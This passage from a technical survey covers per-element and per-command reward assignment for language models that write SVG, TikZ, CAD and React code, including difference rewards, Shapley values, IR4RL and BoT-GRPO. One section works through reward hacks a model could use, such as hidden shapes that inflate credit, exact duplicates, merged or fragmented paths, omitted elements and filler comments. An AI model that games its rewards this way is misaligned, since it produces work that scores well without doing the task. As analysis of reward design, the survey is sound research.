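The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so if the other agents' actions stay fixed, any change in agent $i$'s action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states this for every reward made by subtracting from $G$ a term the agent can't influence.

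Subtraction also removes much of the noise that the other agents cause. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes an experiment in which many agents each choose a night to visit a bar, and the team's reward depends on attendance. When only one night counted, agents that all received the team's reward took 1,250 simulated weeks to learn the best behaviour, five times as long as agents with difference rewards. When every night counted, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. A whole-image reward has a similar weakness, because the reward each element receives also depends on all the other elements.

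The default action can be hard to choose, as Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out. Their method, COMA, compares an agent's action with the actions it would typically take:

$$A_i = Q(u) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i)\, Q(u_{-i}, u'_i)$$

Here $Q$ is a network's prediction of the team's future reward, and $\pi_i(u'_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would choose action $u'_i$. The sum is called a counterfactual baseline. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate controller for each unit. COMA won 4 to 10 percentage points more often than a version with an ordinary baseline, although the smallest lead is within the margin of error.

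Whether training encourages a crooked house in a drawing depends on what the drawing is compared with. Suppose the drawing scores 0.6 with the crooked house, 0.5 with no house, and 0.7 on average with the houses the model usually draws. The removal score is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so training would encourage the crooked house. A counterfactual baseline uses the 0.7 average instead, which gives an advantage of −0.1 and would discourage it. Estimating that average requires either a network that predicts scores or rendering the drawing with many alternative houses.

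A remedy that needs less compute is to compare the house's removal score with those of the houses in the other rollouts for the same image, but this requires matching elements across rollouts.

*ViCo* (2026) uses counterfactual baselines for chart code, but for the turns of a longer exchange rather than for single elements. Without these baselines, the pass rate on RealChart2Code, a chart benchmark, fell from 98.8% to 47.1%. A drop this large looks more like a breakdown in training than slower learning.

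### Removal, drawing order and Shapley values

Removal scores have another problem: they need not add up to the score of the picture. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, always do. To find an element's Shapley value, imagine adding the elements one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that this element makes when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq E \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

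$E$ is the set of all $N$ elements, and $v(T)$ is the score, relative to a blank canvas, of a picture that contains only the elements in $T$. Those elements keep their usual layering.

Two examples show how the methods differ. In both, the finished picture scores 0.6 and a blank canvas scores 0. In the first, the program draws the same brown rectangle twice in the same place, and either copy alone would score 0.6. In the second, the program draws a red disc and then a white bar across it to make a no-entry sign, and either shape alone would score 0.

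| Method | Two identical rectangles | Total | Disc and bar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Drawing order | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 |

Removing one rectangle leaves the other, so neither gets any credit. Removing the disc or the bar destroys the whole sign, so each gets credit for all of it. If the shapes are scored in drawing order, the first rectangle raises the score from 0 to 0.6 and the second adds nothing, while the disc adds nothing and the bar gets the credit for completing the sign. Shapley values average over the possible orders, and each shape comes first in half of them. A rectangle gets 0.6 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and the disc gets the reverse, so each averages 0.3.

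No method handles both cases well. Scoring elements in drawing order, which Kaduri and colleagues use as a training reward, correctly assigns the superfluous rectangle nothing but undervalues the disc. Passing some of the bar's reward back to earlier code would correct that. Shapley values credit the disc and the bar fairly but assign the superfluous rectangle as much as the first one. They also take a lot of computation, since 27 elements can form about 134 million partial pictures, so in practice one would have to estimate them from a sample of orders.

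The choice of method matters less for simple pictures. If the shapes don't overlap and similarity is a plain sum over pixels, each shape changes the similarity by the same amount whichever others are present, so the three methods agree.

Researchers have also used Shapley values in other kinds of language-model training. *SCAR* (2025) uses them to divide the reward for a text among its parts. The shares add up to the original reward, and the paper proves that dividing it this way doesn't change the best policy. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values in GRPO to divide the reward for an unordered set of candidate answers. The elements of an SVG program, however, are ordered, because the model writes each one after seeing the earlier ones.

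### How a model could exploit removal scores

Without a training experiment, we can only infer the likely reward hacks from the formula. In the most serious one, the model can raise one element's score by making the others worse. The theory of difference rewards assumes a separate agent for each action, so no agent can change the term that the method subtracts, but here a single language model writes all the elements.

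Suppose a picture scores 0.6 with its house and 0.5 without it, so the house earns 0.1. The model then adds a bright red rectangle that is hidden behind the house. The picture looks the same and still scores 0.6, but deleting the house now exposes the rectangle and lowers the score to 0.3, so the house earns 0.3. The rectangle earns 0, because deleting it changes nothing. A model that receives the sum of the elements' rewards therefore gains 0.2 by adding a useless rectangle, and it could put one behind every shape.

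Scoring elements in drawing order isn't vulnerable to this trick. Adding the rectangle lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3, and adding the house then raises it to 0.6, so the total is 0.1 as before. With the rest of the drawing fixed, the Shapley values are −0.1 for the rectangle and 0.2 for the house, which also add up to 0.1.

**Duplicates.** An exact copy can hide the penalty for a bad element. If a stray disc scores −0.05, drawing it twice gives both discs a score of 0, because deleting either one leaves the other in place. The faults planted by Zhu and colleagues included shifted copies but not exact ones, so their test doesn't cover this case. An exact copy also removes the credit for a good element. If the other rollouts draw a leaf once and it scores 0.2, a program that draws it twice gets 0 for each copy. A comparison between rollouts would then discourage both copies, although the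 picture needs one of them.

SVG models already produce duplicates without any such incentive. In *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026), a model given its partial drawing as it works tended to fall into loops, such as redrawing the outline of the same leaf. The remedy was to reject any new path that changed almost no pixels. *Same Pixels, Different Documents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with "redundant coverage", the share of painted pixels that keep their colour no matter which single element is hidden.

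**Hidden elements.** A shape that lies entirely behind others scores 0, so only a length penalty like the one in *RefineSVG* would discourage useless hidden shapes. Some hidden parts are useful, however. If a designer moves the house, the sky behind it should be intact. Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that fully covered pixels give no gradient for the shape beneath them, so a model can't learn to complete that shape from an error measured on the finished picture.

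A model could hide a harmful shape by merging it with a useful one. If two shapes of the same colour score 0.10 and −0.02, a single path containing both might score about 0.08, and the negative score would disappear. Cutting paths at each `M` command separates the shapes again, but the model could avoid this by drawing the first shape, running a line to the second, drawing that, and returning along the same line. The path then contains only one `M`, and the connecting line is invisible if the path has a fill but no stroke, because the line encloses no area. This resembles the blank-line trick in mathematics, where a model put its whole solution into one step.

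If the reward is the sum of the scores, the model has the opposite incentive, to divide a shape into pieces that count only together. The two halves of the no-entry sign already earn a total of 1.2, and ten such pieces would earn 6.0 for the same picture. People would notice the difference when they tried to edit it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested twelve tools that convert images to SVG and found that the tools often break parts into many fragments. Among edits to multi-shape parts that succeed when a program gathers the fragments, between 64% and 88% fail if the user can select only one object with one click.

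**Missing elements.** Removal scores don't penalise a program for leaving an element out. A program without the label has no label code to score, and its sky, sun and house may all score well. Leaving elements out is even safer if training only penalises harmful ones, because including an element then can't earn a positive score. *GVR-Coder*'s deductions for layout defects have the same problem. A whole-image reward does fall when something is missing, so removal scores could supplement it but not replace it.

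### Local rewards that researchers have tested

Comparing each part with its counterpart in the target avoids some of these problems. *PartPO* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this for code that builds 3D objects in the modelling program Blender. The code has a labelled block for each part, such as a chair's legs or seat. One reward measures how fully the generated part covers the target part of the same name. Another measures how much of the generated part lies on the target object. Both apply only to the tokens in that part's block, while a reward for the whole shape applies to every token.

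A misplaced backrest therefore gets a low score even if the chair looks worse without one. A red block hidden inside the seat wouldn't raise the seat's score. But the geometry reward doesn't discourage duplicates, because a second leg in exactly the same place as the first lies on the object just as well. Missing parts still affect only the reward for the whole shape.

Training with these rewards cut the Chamfer distance, which measures the gap between the generated and target shapes, by 53% on ShapeNetCore and 60% on ABO, two collections of 3D models. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also beat reinforcement learning with a single reward for each program. They attribute the gains to more accurate parts and to credit that follows the structure of the code. But the part rewards carry information about the target that a reward for the whole shape lacks, so some of the lead may come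 from that information rather than from local credit. The method also depends on knowing the target's parts. Zhang and colleagues found them with an image-segmentation model, but an ordinary picture of a house has no such part labels.

A second experiment, in *Detect Anything in Graphic Design* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), scores elements in order. The model was trained to list the elements of posters and other designs, starting with the bottom layer. It gives each element's position and type but doesn't write drawing code. The reward for an element is the change in the list's F1 score when the model adds it, minus the average change at the same point in rollouts that had similar scores so far. Training with a combination of these rewards and the usual GRPO advantage reached 79.7, compared with 74.2 for GRPO alone.

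Zhu, Li and colleagues argue that an element's reward should depend only on that element and the ones before it. Removal scores break this rule, because a later shape can cover or duplicate an earlier one and so change its score. When they replaced the change in F1 with a measure of how well each element overlapped its match in the target, which also depended on later elements, the result was 55.8, barely above the 54.8 before reinforcement learning. However, this reward gave superfluous elements zero, whereas the change in F1 would have been negative, so the dependence on later elements may not be the only reason for the poor result.

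## Rewarding each drawing command by how it changes the picture

When a method scores the parts of a drawing in the order the model writes them, each score depends only on the code so far. Kaduri and colleagues score single drawing commands this way. These are smaller than elements, since one SVG path can contain dozens of commands. Their method, IR4RL (Intermediate Renders for Reinforcement Learning), renders the picture after every command and rewards the command for bringing the picture closer to the target. It adds this local reward to an ordinary whole-image reward.

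On SVG illustrations, training with both rewards left less than a quarter of the squared error that remained after training with the whole-image reward alone. That gap probably overstates the value of rewarding each command, because the whole-image baseline had hardly improved on this measure.

### Rendering half a program

A program cut off partway usually won't run because some of its tags or brackets are still open, so IR4RL closes them. In the sky–sun–house program, adding `</svg>` after the circle gives a valid picture of the sky and the sun.

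The SVG experiments use OmniSVG-4B, a model that writes only path commands, coordinates and colours, so ordinary software adds the surrounding tags. Kaduri and colleagues render the picture after every command that moves the pen, draws a line, curve or arc, or closes a path, which is about once every 6.7 tokens.

Suppose the model draws the brown house as the path `M20 50 L60 50 L60 85 L20 85 Z`. The renderer fills an unfinished path by joining its last point to its first. After two commands the path is only a line, which encloses no area, so nothing appears. The third command produces a triangle that covers half the house, and the fourth completes the rectangle. Until the path is finished, the shape is black instead of brown.

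Scoring these partial pictures can give misleading rewards. The first two commands receive no reward, although they set the top edge of the house. A shape that is meant to be pale may even lower the score while it is still black, and the token that sets its colour then receives all the reward for the improvement. IR4RL therefore passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens.

### From changes in score to an advantage

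Let $F_0$ be the score of the blank canvas and $F_j$ the score after command $j$. The reward for command $j$ is the change it makes:

$$\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$$

If $b_j$ is the position of the last token of command $j$, the process term for the token at position $t$ is

$$A^{\text{process}}_t = \sum_{j:\,b_j \ge t} \lambda^{\,b_j - t}\,\Delta_j.$$

Each token is credited with the change made by its own command plus the changes made by all later commands. Each change is multiplied by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every token of distance.

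Suppose the blank canvas scores 0.10 and three commands bring the score to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.70. The changes are 0.30, −0.05 and 0.35. To keep the arithmetic short, let the weight halve from one command to the next. The last token of each command then receives:

| Command | Change | Calculation | Process term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 | 0.13 |
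| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Command 2 made the picture worse but still gets a positive number, because a large improvement follows it. That is right if the improvement depended on command 2, as the white bar of a no-entry sign depends on the red disc beneath it, but wrong if command 2 was a mistake.

The full advantage of token $t$ in program $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \alpha\,A^{\text{process}}_{i,t},$$

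where $A^{\text{outcome}}_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole program. Results improved as $\alpha$ rose to about 10 and no further. At that weight, a command that raises the score by 0.1 gains an extra advantage of 1, which is as much as a program gets for scoring one standard deviation above its group's average.

The outcome term matters because a program can consist entirely of helpful commands and still stop too soon, which only the final score penalises.

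### How far back the credit should go

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate scores cancel, and every token of command $j$ receives $F_M - F_{j-1}$, the final score minus the score before that command. In the example, the three commands receive 0.60, 0.30 and 0.35.

These numbers differ from command to command, but on average they teach the model nothing that the final score alone would not. Let $b$ be any number that the earlier code has already fixed, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes token $y$ next. The contribution of $b$ to the expected update is

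$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The score $F_{j-1}$ is such a number, so subtracting it is a valid baseline: it can change the noise in the updates but not their average. (IR4RL also divides each program's update by the program's length, which depends on later tokens, so this holds only approximately.)

Credit can therefore be local only if $\lambda$ is below 1. Kaduri and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = 0.9$. Since $0.9^{6.6}$ is about 0.5, credit halves every 6.6 tokens, or almost exactly once per SVG command, and about 3% remains five commands back.

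Such a fast decay favours early visible gains. Suppose the two commands in one program change the score by 0.30 and 0.05, while those in a second program change it by 0 and 0.60. If the weight halves between commands, the opening command's process term is 0.325 in the first program and 0.30 in the second, although the second ends with a much better picture. The outcome term corrects this. In a group of only these two programs, the outcome advantages are −1 and 1, and adding ten times the process terms gives the opening commands totals of 2.25 and 4.0.

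The decay also rewards shorter programs. Suppose a model draws a rough rectangle that raises the score by 0.30, then covers it with an exact house that adds 0.10. The rectangle gets 0.35, although its removal score would be zero. Drawing the house straight away would have earned 0.40, so the shorter program does better. With $\lambda = 1$, the first command would get 0.40 in either program.

The process term has the same form as generalised advantage estimation, a standard technique in which a second network predicts the final reward. IR4RL replaces that prediction with the score of the partial picture. This score is a poor substitute because a half-finished picture scores low even when the program is going well. Most commands therefore look better than expected, and an average command gets a positive value when its advantage should be zero.

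IR4RL also does not centre the process term by subtracting the group's average. If four programs open with shapes that raise the score by 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, training makes all four openings more likely. Subtracting the average of 0.275 would make the two weaker ones less likely. Over many groups, the average effect would be much the same with or without centring, but without it, each update also makes whatever the model happened to write more likely.

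This makes the comparison of $\lambda$ values hard to interpret. The SVG score runs from −1 for a blank canvas to 1 for a perfect copy. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the first command gets a process term of 19 if the program ends at 0.9, and 17 if it ends at 0.7. These terms are much larger than the outcome advantages, which are around 1, yet they differ only slightly between the better program and the worse one. With centring or a smaller $\alpha$, $\lambda = 1$ might have done better.

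The test of rendering frequency is easier to interpret. Kaduri and colleagues rendered the picture either after every command or only after every few commands, and kept the rest of the training the same. The results got worse as they rendered less often.

### Results on SVG

The SVG model trained on only 700 images for 300 steps. Each step used eight images, with 16 programs for each image. The score was the pixel reward from RLRF. Kaduri and colleagues also trained the same base model with the outcome term alone, with the process term alone, and with RAFT, a simpler method that samples many drawings per image, keeps the best one and fine-tunes the model on it.

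| Training | Illustrations: DINO | Illustrations: squared error | Illustrations: tokens | Icons: squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 85.48 | 5.11 | 11,300 | 5.80 |
| RAFT | 92.20 | 4.60 | 4,800 | 2.57 |
| Outcome only | 92.85 | 5.08 | 5,700 | 4.12 |
| Process only | 95.89 | 2.27 | 3,500 | 2.20 |
| Both | 97.48 | 1.17 | 2,500 | 1.23 |

The process term alone accounts for most of the improvement over outcome-only training, and adding the outcome term roughly halves the remaining error.

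Human preferences agreed with the measurements. Thirty participants made 1,500 judgments, comparing pairs of drawings with the original image. They preferred IR4RL's drawings to those from outcome-only training 74.0% of the time, to those from RAFT 74.9% of the time and to those from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose commercial model, 60.6% of the time.

More data and a larger model made little difference. Training on 10,000 images instead of 700 gave a squared error of 1.27 on illustrations, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.20. When the researchers sampled many drawings per image and kept the best, the trained model's lead over the others shrank. This suggests that training mainly makes the model produce good drawings more often, and that the base model could already produce many of them occasionally.

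### How strong was the whole-image baseline?

Outcome-only training lowered the squared error on illustrations only from 5.11 to 5.08. Whole-image rewards can do far better, since RLRF used much the same reward and cut the error of a 7-billion-parameter model by more than half. The baseline's DINO score did rise by seven points, and its error on icons fell by more than a quarter. The reward also ignores overall brightness and contrast, which the squared error includes. But RAFT used no local credit and still had the lower error on both sets.

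The number of samples may explain much of this. The outcome-only run sampled about 38,000 programs over 300 steps, in groups of 16. RLRF sampled about a million, in groups of 64. Averaging out the noise in a single score takes many programs, so training on a single score should work worst in a short run with small groups. RAFT sampled 32 drawings per image in each of 15 rounds. If every round covered all 700 images, that makes 336,000 programs, nearly nine times as many as in the outcome-only run.

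The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn more from a small number of programs with local rewards than with a whole-image reward. It doesn't show that this advantage would remain after a million programs.

Kaduri and colleagues acknowledge that the extra renderings add computation during training, but they don't compare the methods at equal training time. A program of 2,048 tokens, the longest they allowed in testing, contains about 300 commands, so it needs about 300 renderings instead of one. This may not matter much for SVG. In *Render-in-the-Loop*, which also renders partial drawings, rendering took 0.04 of the 43 seconds needed to generate a picture. TikZ is slower to render because LaTeX has to compile each partial figure.

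Part of IR4RL's gain in accuracy may come from finishing pictures within the limit of 2,048 tokens. The base model's programs were so long that many may have hit the limit with the picture unfinished. The limit counts OmniSVG's own tokens, which are larger units than those in the table.

The study includes no specific test for reward hacking. The method rules out some known tricks, such as repeatedly drawing and covering a shape or splitting a shape into more commands. The model also can't shrink the canvas through the `viewBox` attribute, since it doesn't write that part of the file. It improved on measures outside the reward and in human judgments, so it is unlikely that it was merely exploiting the pixel score. But nobody inspected the code for hidden or badly organised shapes, which the measures couldn't detect and the participants couldn't see.

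### Results on TikZ

For TikZ, Kaduri and colleagues trained DeTikZify-v2, an 8-billion-parameter model for scientific figures, on about 25,000 examples. They rendered the figure after every complete statement, such as a `\draw` command with its closing semicolon. They computed the score by cutting both images into patches, describing each patch with an image-recognition network and measuring how much the two sets differed.

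The table gives DreamSim similarity, where higher is better. The right-hand column comes from a separate comparison of the reward terms, made after 30% of the training schedule.

| Training | Full schedule | 30% of the schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 80.3 | – |
| RAFT | 81.5 | – |
| Outcome only | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Process only | – | 81.1 |
| Both | 86.9 | 83.8 |

The baseline is more convincing here because outcome-only training clearly improved the model and slightly beat the 83.6 scored by DeTikZify-v2.5, a published model trained with whole-image rewards. IR4RL's lead of 3.0 points is smaller than its lead on SVG but is probably a better guide to what local rewards can add.

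With both terms, the model reached about the same score after 30% of the schedule as outcome-only training reached at the end. The comparison is rough because the measures of code similarity differ so much between the two sets of results that the test conditions may not have been the same.

The process term alone helped much less on TikZ than on SVG, barely beating the outcome term at 81.1 to 80.9. One reason may be that a TikZ statement ends only about every 20 tokens. If $\lambda$ was again 0.9, the first token of a 20-token statement gets 14% of the reward for its own statement and hardly any of the reward for later ones. A decay that suits short SVG commands is probably too fast for TikZ.

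With local rewards, the model's programs also shrank from 1,300 tokens to 600, and their overlap with the reference code fell from 7.0 to 3.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Kaduri and colleagues say that some decline is expected because reinforcement learning doesn't reward matching the reference. But outcome-only training doesn't reward it either, and there the overlap rose slightly to 7.4. The low overlap could mean that the new code is simpler or that it is harder for a person to edit.

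### One operation at a time in computer-aided design

Programs for computer-aided design (CAD) build a solid through a series of operations, such as stretching a flat outline into a block, drilling a hole or rounding an edge. Software can compare the solid with the target after each operation. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that both solids fill divided by the volume that at least one fills. Identical solids have an IoU of 100%.

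In *CADENA*, Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild 3D objects in this way. At every step the model sees the target and its own unfinished solid overlaid in different colours, and writes one more operation. It doesn't see the code it has already written. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 20 million single steps, then applied reinforcement learning on about 4,000 objects.

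During reinforcement learning, the model builds each object once by always choosing its most probable operation. At each stage of that build, it also proposes 32 next operations. The reward for a proposal is the IoU of the solid it produces, or zero if the code fails, and GRPO compares the 32 rewards with each other.

All 32 proposals start from the same solid, so rewarding the new IoU gives the same advantages as rewarding the change in IoU. The method therefore resembles IR4RL with centring added and backward credit removed. An operation gets a positive advantage only if it does better than the model's typical operation at that point, which is similar to how counterfactual baselines work for teams of agents.

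This design's weakness is that it scores each operation only by its immediate effect. It discards a group if none of the 32 proposals raises the IoU, so the model can't learn an operation that helps raise the IoU only after later ones. Kabisov and colleagues also report that when an early operation sets the wrong plane, the model works around the mistake instead of undoing it.

| Test set | IoU before (%) | IoU after (%) | Invalid programs before (%) | Invalid programs after (%) |
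| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCAD | 91.7 | 96.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Fusion 360 | 88.8 | 94.1 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| MCB | 75.2 | 88.2 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| CADENA-Bench | 73.9 | 87.6 | 12.8 | 1.6 |

The gains are largest on MCB and CADENA-Bench, which contain real mechanical parts. The average IoU leaves out invalid programs, which probably come mostly from difficult objects, so the table may understate the improvement. The experiments did not include a version trained with one reward per finished program, so the results show that rewards for single operations work well but not whether they work better than a whole-object reward.

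The choice of score mattered a great deal, because scoring every operation did not protect the model against a flawed measure. The researchers also tried rewarding a measure of their own, which checks whether points on the two surfaces lie close together and face the same way. On a sample of MCB parts, training on this surface measure raised it from 68.6 to 72.9 but lowered IoU from 80.3% to 75.9%. Training on IoU instead raised the surface measure to 70.3 and IoU to 87.5%. The surface measure accepts points out of place by up to 5% of the width of the box around the object, so it probably did little to discourage small misplacements.

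*RLCAD (2025)*, a training environment for CAD commands, reports poor results with IoU alone, and its reward also includes distances between surfaces.

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *SOV-CAD*, reward the change in IoU after each operation but found that the reward made almost no difference. IoU was 0.85 with the reward and 0.84 without it, and the share of invalid programs was 9.7% with it and 5.1% without. During training, their model learns to predict the next operation in existing programs and never tries out operations of its own. It receives the IoU still to be gained as an extra input. Since every one of those programs ends at the target, this input only measures how far the current solid is from completion, which the pictures largely show already. The result is little evidence about local rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the input doesn't compare good choices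 with bad ones.

### Using partial pictures only at generation time

The score of a partial result can also guide a model after training. Kabisov and colleagues tested this by sampling 12 candidates for each operation and keeping the one with the highest IoU. On MCB, this improved the model without reinforcement learning from 75.2% to 82.8%, more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The share of invalid programs fell from 12.0% to 0.4%. Reinforcement learning and sampling together reached 89.5%. However, sampling requires 12 times as many trial operations for every new object, whereas training is done only once.

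*StepCAD* (Nehme and Ahmed, 2026) uses geometric feedback only during search. Its model learns by imitation to choose each operation based on the target and the unfinished solid, and a search guided by IoU then adjusts the finished program.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *CANVAS*, use partial pictures to choose between strokes when a model draws from a written description. A stroke here means a complete element, such as a path or a circle. The method samples several candidates, continues each one briefly and then picks one at random, with odds that depend on the model's own probabilities and on the factor

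$$\psi_k = \exp\{\beta\,(s_k - s_{k-1})\},$$

where $s_k$ is the score of the picture after stroke $k$ and $\beta$ is 64. A stroke that raises the score by 0.05 gets about 25 times the weight of one that leaves it unchanged. Wu and colleagues use the change in score, so that the intermediate scores cancel, because rewarding the score itself at every stroke would favour drawings with more strokes.

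With the SVG model vHector-8B, the method raised the CLIP score from 67.8 to 72.3 but lowered SSIM, which measures local structure, from 65.9 to 59.5. Each drawing took about 18 seconds on four H200 processors. Continuing every candidate to the end of the drawing took about 228 seconds and gave a slightly lower CLIP score of 70.4.

*Render-in-the-Loop* shows the model its partial drawing as an image instead of turning it into a score. Ordinary models don't benefit from this, and GPT-5's perceptual error on illustrations rose from 0.345 to 0.388 when it worked from its own partial pictures. A model fine-tuned on 850,000 drawings with partial pictures had a squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.082 for one fine-tuned on the code alone. The model trained with partial pictures took 1.5 times as long to generate a drawing, and because it can only add shapes, it has to paint over its mistakes.

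IR4RL avoids these drawbacks because it uses partial pictures only in training. The finished model writes its whole program in one pass, without seeing the picture it is drawing. The CADENA model has both advantages, since it sees its unfinished solid while it works and is rewarded for each operation during training.

### Why drawn elements have to stay put

IR4RL needs partial programs to run and elements to stay as they are once drawn. SVG meets both conditions fairly well. A later shape can cover an earlier one but can't move or resize it, so most of the change in the picture after a command comes from that command.

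Chart programs often break this rule. If a line of code adds a bar of height 100 to a chart whose other bars are at most 10 high, the plotting library usually rescales the axis and shrinks all the earlier bars. The score then rises or falls because of changes to bars that the new code didn't draw. On a web page, a style rule at the end of the file can move and recolour everything above it. Each element would then be rewarded for its effect on an unstyled page, and the style rule would get credit for the whole design.

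Even in TikZ, a label at the far right can shift everything else within the image, because a figure normally crops itself to its contents. The patch-based score that Kaduri and colleagues use for TikZ is probably less sensitive to such shifts than a pixel comparison.

Revision also makes it harder to reward each command, because a model that rewrites its program may delete the elements that earned earlier rewards. *RA-CAD (2026)* has a model criticise its CAD code after running it, and scores only the final program. The reward depends on the whole process of writing and revising, so the paper concludes that it can't be divided among single steps.

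## Penalties on faulty lines: React components and ordinary programs

A compiler reports errors in a finished program by line number, so its messages can serve as local rewards without the need to render an unfinished web page. Yang and colleagues tested this with BoT-GRPO (Bag-of-Tokens GRPO) on React, a JavaScript library for building pages from components, which are functions that return HTML-like tags. The model receives a written request, such as one for a dashboard or a form, and writes the whole app in one file.

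With penalties on faulty lines, the model needed roughly half as many training steps as with ordinary GRPO to learn to write code that compiles. When the reward came only from the compiler and a linter (a tool that checks code for likely mistakes), the model learned to write apps that compile but show a blank page.

### From an error message to a token's reward

The reward for the token at position $t$ is

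$$r_t = r_{\text{global}} + w_\ell \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{E}} p_\ell\, \phi(d(t,\ell)), \qquad \phi(d) = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{4}\Big).$$

Every token in the program gets the same global reward $r_{\text{global}}$. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the flagged lines, $p_\ell$ is the penalty on line $\ell$, $d(t,\ell)$ is the distance in lines between token $t$ and flagged line $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is a weight. Tokens on the flagged line get the full penalty, tokens one, two and three lines away get 75%, 50% and 25% of it, and tokens further away get none.

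Both parts of the reward draw on several sources:

| Source | Global reward | Penalty on a line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | Large penalty if the app doesn't compile or render | −1 |
| ESLint, a linter | −0.5 per fatal error, −0.1 per error, −0.02 per warning | The same amounts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the code | 0 to 1 | −0.1 to −0.3, on up to three lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, viewing a screenshot | 0 to 1 | None |

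Penalties on the same line add up. The judge that reads the code also gives −0.3 to anything that isn't React, so the model can't avoid the compiler by writing plain HTML.

GRPO normally compares one reward per program, but here every token has its own. BoT-GRPO pools the tokens of all $K$ programs in a group. Each token of program $k$ gets the weight $v_k = 1/(K L_k)$, where $L_k$ is the number of tokens in that program, so every program counts equally. If $r_{k,t}$ is the reward of token $t$ in program $k$, the group's average and spread and the token's advantage are

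$$\mu = \sum_{k,t} v_k\, r_{k,t}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{k,t} v_k\,(r_{k,t}-\mu)^2, \qquad A_{k,t} = \frac{r_{k,t}-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a group consists of a 100-token program whose tokens all have reward 0 and a 900-token program whose tokens all have reward 1. A plain average over tokens would be 0.9, so the long program would be only 0.1 above average. The weighted average is 0.5, as in ordinary GRPO.

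Yang and colleagues write that this weighting also corrects GRPO's known bias towards long answers, but that seems to be a mistake, because BoT-GRPO still divides each answer's loss by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this division causes the bias. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens, so among wrong answers the model comes to favour long ones.

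### Ten lines with one fault

This component is missing a closing brace in its sixth line:

```
function Tickets() {
  const [n, setN] = React.useState(0);
  return (
    <main>
      <h1>Tickets sold</h1>
      <button onClick={() => setN(n + 1)>Add</button>
      <p>{n}</p>
    </main>
  );
}
```

Suppose the compiler flags line 6, each line has the same number of tokens, the weight $w_\ell$ is 1, and the global reward is 0 for this program and 1 for one that works. The table gives the advantages in a group where the only other program works and in a group where every program fails with the same pattern of rewards.

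| Lines | Local reward | Advantage beside a working program | Advantage when all programs fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 10 | 0 | −0.41 | 1.18 |
| 3 and 9 | −0.25 | −0.74 | 0.44 |
| 4 and 8 | −0.50 | −1.08 | −0.29 |
| 5 and 7 | −0.75 | −1.42 | −1.03 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.76 | −1.77 |

In the first group, ordinary GRPO would give every line of the faulty program −1. BoT-GRPO gives almost the same average, −0.95, but penalizes the faulty line most. In the second group, ordinary GRPO would give no training signal because all the rewards are equal. BoT-GRPO still makes the faulty line less likely and the lines far from it more likely.

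The reported line isn't always the cause. If a component uses a variable in line 9 that it should have defined in line 2, the compiler flags line 9, and the penalty fades out well before line 2. The fading helps only when the cause is close by, and it also penalises correct lines near a fault, such as the heading in line 5, which gets three quarters of the penalty.

In the second group, clean lines far from the fault have a positive advantage, so training could encourage the model to cheat by adding harmless filler such as comments. A fault that lowers the average reward of a 10-line program by 0.4 lowers that of a 40-line program by only 0.1. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in averaged step scores in mathematics.

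### A bound in place of a guarantee

Potential-based shaping rewards changes in a progress measure, called the potential, and its total doesn't depend on what the model writes as long as the final potential is fixed. With line penalties, a program with two flagged lines loses more reward than a program with one, and nothing offsets the difference, so the penalties can change which program has the highest total reward. In a converse to their theorem, Ng and colleagues proved that any extra reward not defined as a change in potential can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

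Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a weaker assurance. If $S_t$ is a token's local reward before weighting, $w_s$ is its weight and no $S_t$ is larger than $B$ in size, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t=1}^{L_k} w_s\, S_t^{(k)}\right| \le w_s B.$$

Local rewards can therefore change a program's average reward by at most $w_s B$, whatever its length. They can reverse the ranking of two programs only if the programs' weighted global rewards differ by less than $2w_sB$. This is why step grades couldn't outweigh a correct answer in the mathematics experiments.

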